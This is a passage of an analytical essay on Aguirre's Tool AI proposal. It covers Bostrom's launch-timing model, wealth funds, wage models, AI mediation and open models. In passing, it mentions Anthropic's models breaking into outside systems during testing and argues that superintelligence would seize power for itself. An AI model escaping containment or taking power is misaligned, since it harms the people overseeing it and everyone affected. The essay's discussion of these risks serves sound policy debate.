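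Both tasks suit narrow AI for the same reasons. The question in each task stays the same, such as whether an image shows cancer or where a storm will go. Developers have many past cases with known answers, and trained people are already waiting to act on the result. Much medical work isn't like this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting a tumor, from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor turns scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. Among perceptual tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomized trials.

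### Mathematics

General systems have done far better than narrow ones at open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

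In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that a proof checker has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

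The system that worked for three days was almost certainly outside the Gates, because it combined expert ability with a general model and carried out a very long task by itself. OpenAI's model is harder to classify. If a person posed the problem and the model only returned a proof, it was acting as an oracle, which Aguirre would allow in tier 2. But a programmer could probably turn a model that can follow an argument this long into a capable agent, so it may not count as passive.

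A narrow mathematics program would lack much of what made screening and weather forecasting easy. Nobody has a collection of past solutions to an unsolved problem, and the right method may come from a distant branch of mathematics. A researcher has to decide what to try, notice when it fails and try something else. General models are good at this kind of work, which is also close to what Aguirre means by autonomy.

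These proofs are evidence against the idea that narrow tools can match general systems everywhere, but weaker evidence against Aguirre's claim about what people would lose without AGI. Because proofs are easy to check, a passive oracle might deliver much of the benefit. And few people suffer if a conjecture in pure mathematics stays open for another decade.

Biology falls between these cases. Predicting a protein's shape is like forecasting a storm, and AlphaFold does it very well. Working out what causes Alzheimer's disease is open-ended, like mathematics, but testing a good idea may take years of experiments. General systems would probably have an advantage on such problems, though a smaller one than in mathematics.

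### The cost of waiting

Aguirre also argues that if AGI does offer something tools can't, people can wait until somebody knows how to build it safely, and then "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". He says that if they rush, they may lose everything. He calls the delay to cures "a real cost", but adds that a cure is of little use if AI has led to global conflict or the collapse of society.

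The obvious objection is that people will die while superintelligence is delayed. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* states the objection this way: if superintelligence really can cure cancer, then anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this objection in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that 170,000 people die every day and compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

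His simplest model covers only people alive today. They have 40 years left on average, and he assumes that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everybody is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when the risk is below about 97 percent. The threshold is this high mostly because he assumes 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

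This first model leaves out the option Aguirre recommends, which is to wait while the risk falls. A rough calculation shows what waiting ten years might do. It assumes that 8.2 billion people are alive, 62 million of them die each year, a disaster kills everyone, and tools save nobody in the meantime. The last two columns give the expected number of people now alive who would live to benefit from AGI. The risk figures are invented.

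| Risk of disaster today | Yearly fall in that risk | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6.56 billion | 7.05 billion |
| 20% | 1% | 6.56 billion | 6.21 billion |
| 2% | 10% | 8.04 billion | 7.53 billion |
| 50% | 1% | 4.10 billion | 4.15 billion |

Waiting helps about 490 million more people in the top row. In the next row, the risk hardly falls, and 350 million people lose their chance because of the wait. About 7.6 percent of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so if the risk from building AGI today is lower than that, waiting gives a worse result on this measure even if it makes AGI perfectly safe.

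Bostrom's timing model is much less patient. For a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only 8.1 months. The best time to launch in this model is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to match 40 years of remaining life. That makes the target risk 18.6 percent, which takes 8.1 months to reach.

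But 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The average person has 40 years left because most deaths come late in life, and assuming a constant death rate moves many of those deaths into the waiting period. With today's actual death rate, the formula gives a target risk of about 6 percent and a wait of about 11 years. The best wait would be slightly shorter because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So by Bostrom's own way of counting, a delay of about a decade can be reasonable if the risk is substantial and falls steadily.

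Whether it would fall steadily is hard to know. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have an AGI to study, so he often favors building one quickly and pausing before its release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Aguirre wants to stop before anyone builds AGI. This gives researchers less to study, but avoids the danger that an AGI breaks into outside systems during testing, as Anthropic's models did. Bostrom also warns that a pause could drive development underground, put it in military hands or turn into a permanent ban.

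The answer changes again if future generations count. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a ten-year delay would affect them very little, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Existing people also have conflicting interests, since someone who is 85 or seriously ill has more reason to favor an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

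Good tools would make delaying AGI less harmful. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging treatments, from either specialized AI or ordinary research, could push the best launch date for AGI back considerably because more people would survive the delay. He doubts that death rates would fall quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials. But trials would also slow AGI's cures, so an early launch would save fewer of the people now close to death than his model implies.

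## What kind of society does he picture, and what would it take?

Aguirre doesn't expect tools to produce a good society by themselves. Even without AGI, a few companies or governments could own the best tools and use them to dominate everyone else. In *Keep the Future Human* he therefore suggests institutions that would spread AI's benefits and help people govern themselves. He sketches most of them in a paragraph or less, and people have tried only some of them.

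### Sharing power and money

Everyone would have access to an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to its user, the kind of duty that obliges a lawyer to put a client's interests first. Without that duty, an assistant asked to find a mortgage might steer its user to a bank that pays the assistant's maker a commission. Aguirre also wants these assistants to help people deal with large companies and bureaucracies, which they now face alone. Public bodies, nonprofits and certified companies would provide the assistants. He expects assistants to become less loyal if nobody intervenes.

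Some AI would belong to the public. Governments could develop it under democratic oversight, or nonprofits could develop it as Mozilla does the Firefox browser. Aguirre thinks the difficulty is institutional rather than technical, and he asks for real-world experiments. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025, is one example, though it is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

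AI companies would also pay the people whose work and feedback train their models, an idea known as "data dignity". Aguirre concedes that this goes against the industry's business model and would need legal action. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but this settled a claim over pirated copies and was not a royalty that continues for as long as a model earns money.

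Governments could also tax AI companies, put part of the money into a sovereign wealth fund that holds the companies' shares, and pay the dividends to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982. An AI fund's payments would depend on how large the industry becomes. If an American fund owned a tenth of an industry worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each American would receive about $120 a year. Paying each person $12,000 would take a fund a hundred times as large. Aguirre notes that only some governments could create such a fund and mentions a more radical version that all of humanity would own jointly.

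### Finding out what is true and what people want

Aguirre blames much of the weakness of today's institutions on the way people share and discuss information. In the *Clearer Thinking* interview, he imagined being able to trace any statement back to its source, either a person's mind or real-world data such as a verified photograph. Loyal assistants could check the details.

C2PA, an industry coalition he cites, has developed a standard that does part of this. A camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a photo, and editing software adds a signed record of each change. These records can show where a picture came from, but not whether its caption is true. They only help if cameras, software and websites all preserve them.

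People could also "talk to a city" through an AI system that has processed the views and needs of millions of residents. A mayor might ask why one district opposes a tram line and what would change people's minds.

Talk to the City, the pilot that Aguirre cites, is more modest. The AI Objectives Institute developed it to sort comments and videos into themes and display them in graphs, according to PDIS's *Echoes of the Past, Voices of the Future*, a post on a Taiwanese government blog. At a meeting in Taiwan, Jia-Wei Cui said that people from Chatham House, a British think tank, had used it to turn data from international participants into reports for OpenAI. Summaries of consultations are useful, but they are far from a conversation with a city, and even good ones don't guarantee better decisions.

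Researchers have tested AI mediation more thoroughly. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a large British study of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might support, and a second predicts how much each person would endorse them. The participants rank the drafts and criticize the top one, and the system revises it.

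*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator, which is a modest advantage. The AI's larger advantage is scale, since *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, far more than a human could.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never talk to one another. Another critic, Volpe, argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) aims for less than full agreement. It defines common ground as what people will accept for the sake of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. Mediation could then clarify what a group still disagrees about before it votes or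 negotiates.

People still have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* attempts to solve this by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time but take people out of the discussions Aguirre wants them to have.

### An Apollo project

Aguirre argues that a race between the United States and China to build AGI would only determine which country superintelligence takes over first, because superintelligence would take power for itself instead of giving it to the country that built it. He thinks an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI would barely speed up companies that are already investing as much as they can, and would provoke China to start its own.

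He suggests an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI instead. The government would develop security features for AI chips and the infrastructure to manage them. It would also fund research on formal verification, a national effort to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure, and scientific research that uses AI.

A country would benefit from much of this even if its rivals did nothing similar, because a power grid running on verified software is harder for anyone to attack. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries suggest that the effort to produce verified software has become much more practical since Aguirre proposed it, although private companies did that work.

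The UK's research agency ARIA has a similar public program, Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, whose Open Agency Architecture influenced Aguirre, led the program but has since changed direction. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he still considers verified software essential but no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI is plausible. If he is right, the Apollo project could still go ahead, but the international limits on AGI could not.

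### Would wages hold up?

Aguirre believes that closing the Gates would bring higher productivity "without the vanished human wages". He bases this on work by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do increasingly complex ones as AI improves.

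The economy needs every kind of task, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. If software drafts building plans in seconds, a city can start more buildings and needs more people to construct them. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into fewer jobs. Eventually some have to compete with machines, and then nobody will pay a worker more than a machine costs to do the same job.

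A simplified version with invented numbers shows the pattern. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers, and suppose a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. One standard formula for tasks that depend on each other gives

output *Y* = 1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

wage = (*Y*(1 − *a*)/*L*)²

These formulas hold until *a* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Beyond that point, some workers do the same tasks as machines, and the wage stays at 1. The table shows output per worker and wages, both starting at 1.

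| Tasks machines can do | Output, 9 machines per worker | Wage, 9 machines per worker | Wage, 99 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With nine machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 68 percent of tasks. They fall back to their starting level by the time machines can do 90 percent, even though output keeps rising until then. With 99 machines per worker, wages peak at 90 percent, and the peak is much higher. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation.

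In Korinek and Suh's full model, wages also depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save. If there isn't, wages can rise forever, provided that enough very complex tasks remain. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's overview, describes a baseline scenario in which full automation takes 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before it is complete. Korinek and Suh also model a faster scenario that takes five years.

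The model only partly supports Aguirre. Wages depend on how many tasks machines can do, whether one AGI or a thousand narrow tools do them. His limits would keep wages rising only if they left enough necessary work for people, perhaps including decisions that the law reserved for humans. A limit could help even if wages had already begun to fall. In the table, if automation stopped at 90 percent while the number of machines per worker grew from 9 to 99, the wage would rise from 1 to 30. But Aguirre would limit computation and the combination of three properties, and neither limit sets the share of tasks that machines do.

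In the simplified version, all workers are also interchangeable, so a translator who loses a job can immediately take any other. Aguirre is less optimistic and expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even without AGI. He thinks this will probably require a basic income or a basic share of assets, along with a cultural shift toward paying people well for work that is hard to automate.

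### Tools that replace expertise

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika put more weight on how people use a tool than on what kind of system it is. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which are only useful to someone with the right skills. An automation tool has to work almost perfectly, while a collaboration tool can be useful even if it often falls short.

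Their distinction exposes a gap in Aguirre's scheme. CheXpert, a program that reads X-rays, is narrow and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, so it easily qualifies as Tool AI. In an MIT experiment, it outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika blame the design, since the program imitated a radiologist's judgment and gave doctors little way to tell when to trust it.

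They also discuss the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, put a working aircraft into a stall. A heads-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, keeps the pilot flying the plane and so in practice. People need tools that maintain their skills if they are to make the key decisions, as Aguirre wants.

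Autor and Manyika don't object to full automation where it works, as it does in elevators. They predicted that AI would not be ready to take over most expert work for most of the next decade, which already looks too cautious for programming and mathematics. If an AI system becomes reliable enough to work alone, their argument gives companies little reason to keep a human expert involved.

### Harms from tools

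Aguirre judged that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. Today's leading systems are much more capable, so his judgment doesn't cover them.

Apart from job losses, Aguirre worries about misuse, impersonation and manipulation. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon now has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to help. A capable AI system that does whatever its user wants would remove that obstacle. This complicates his plan, because loyal assistants would also need limits on what they do for users. He thinks improvements to current safeguards may be enough if developers control access to their systems.

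Machines that pass for people make it easier to run scams and create fake sexual images, and could also disrupt public debate. Aguirre would restrict such impersonation by law and hold developers liable for systems that do it. He also wants watermarks on AI-generated content.

The last danger is manipulation. Aguirre expects companies to create addictive content for each user and to use AI assistants to sell and persuade, much as they now use search engines and social media feeds. He thinks rules on privacy, data rights and manipulation could reduce the problem, but he doesn't find society's failure to control social media encouraging. Closing the Gates would do little to prevent this, because a chatbot can persuade someone without acting on its own. A fiduciary duty would address it more directly, because it would require the assistant to put its user's interests first, and a company could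 not then lawfully design it to keep the user hooked.

### Open models

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run the model without its developer's permission and remove its safeguards. Aguirre admits to an "acute tension" between decentralizing power and keeping AI safe. He wants strong restrictions on which powerful models developers may publish. He doubts that open models would spread power very far anyway, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the operating system market even though free alternatives have existed for decades.

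Aguirre would keep control of the most powerful tools fairly centralized while sharing access and income widely. But people would then depend on whoever runs the models. A government could cut off its critics' access or repeal the assistants' duty of loyalty, and Aguirre warns that governments may use AI to hold on to power. Citizens who had their own copy of a model would be better protected.

In the July 2025 *Clearer Thinking* interview, Aguirre said that open models had been basically fine so far but that an open AGI would be disastrous. He worried that people would cross the threshold between the two before they noticed. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model that hacked several versions of Firefox, suggests that they may already have crossed it for cyberattacks. Aguirre also expects any AI capability to spread in the long run, because it is useful software. His restrictions would therefore mostly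 give people time to build defenses.

### The Foresight Institute's 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, published a longer description of a Tool AI future in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre and Korinek, though the institute stresses that contributors don't necessarily endorse the result. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as one of two plausible futures for 2035 for readers to criticize and test, rather than as a prediction.

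In Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, Tool AI means advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgment. The scenario resembles Aguirre's plan but gives more detail about money. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay citizens dividends as "universal basic capital", though poverty remains a problem. This world has automated a good deal of work without AGI, so it could end up on either side of the peak in Korinek and Suh's model.

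Erkers discusses the main trade-off, between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). She also considers how to combine Tool AI with the companion scenario, "d/acc", which relies on decentralized and defensive technology. This might ease Aguirre's problem with open models, since better defenses would make it less dangerous to spread powerful tools widely.

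Nearly every expert the authors interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader who commented on the Foresight Institute's announcement found this surprising. Only one of 39 respondents to that reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. Neither group is a representative sample, and the survey question implied a permanent ban. One of the authors replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim way to give society time to prepare for AGI. Aguirre would leave the decision to build AGI to humanity as a whole.

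### Political support

A broad coalition now supports some of these ideas. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans, without the major AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that March. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

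The Declaration's signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, many of which are less specific than Aguirre's proposals. It calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly" but doesn't mention a wealth fund. It would give people the right to delete their data, but not to earn royalties from it. It would require loyalty from AI systems in professions that already have fiduciary duties, such as law and medicine, whereas Aguirre wants loyal assistants for everyone. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. For highly autonomous systems whose controllability isn't obvious, it calls for independent review before development, which is milder than Aguirre's rule that the Gates stay closed to AGI.

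Polls also show support for controlling AI, though the wording matters. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely US voters to choose between two approaches. *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026) summarizes the first as keeping humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight, clear limits and corporate accountability, and the second as fast development with light regulation. Voters preferred human control by 80 percent to 10, including 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters. But the institute campaigns for human control, and that option combines several popular ideas with no drawbacks mentioned in the summary.

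Gallup did ask about a trade-off, and found that 80 percent of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. That is better evidence of support for regulation, but someone could want those rules and still want AGI. In the same research, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of those people might turn against Aguirre's limits if China didn't adopt them too.
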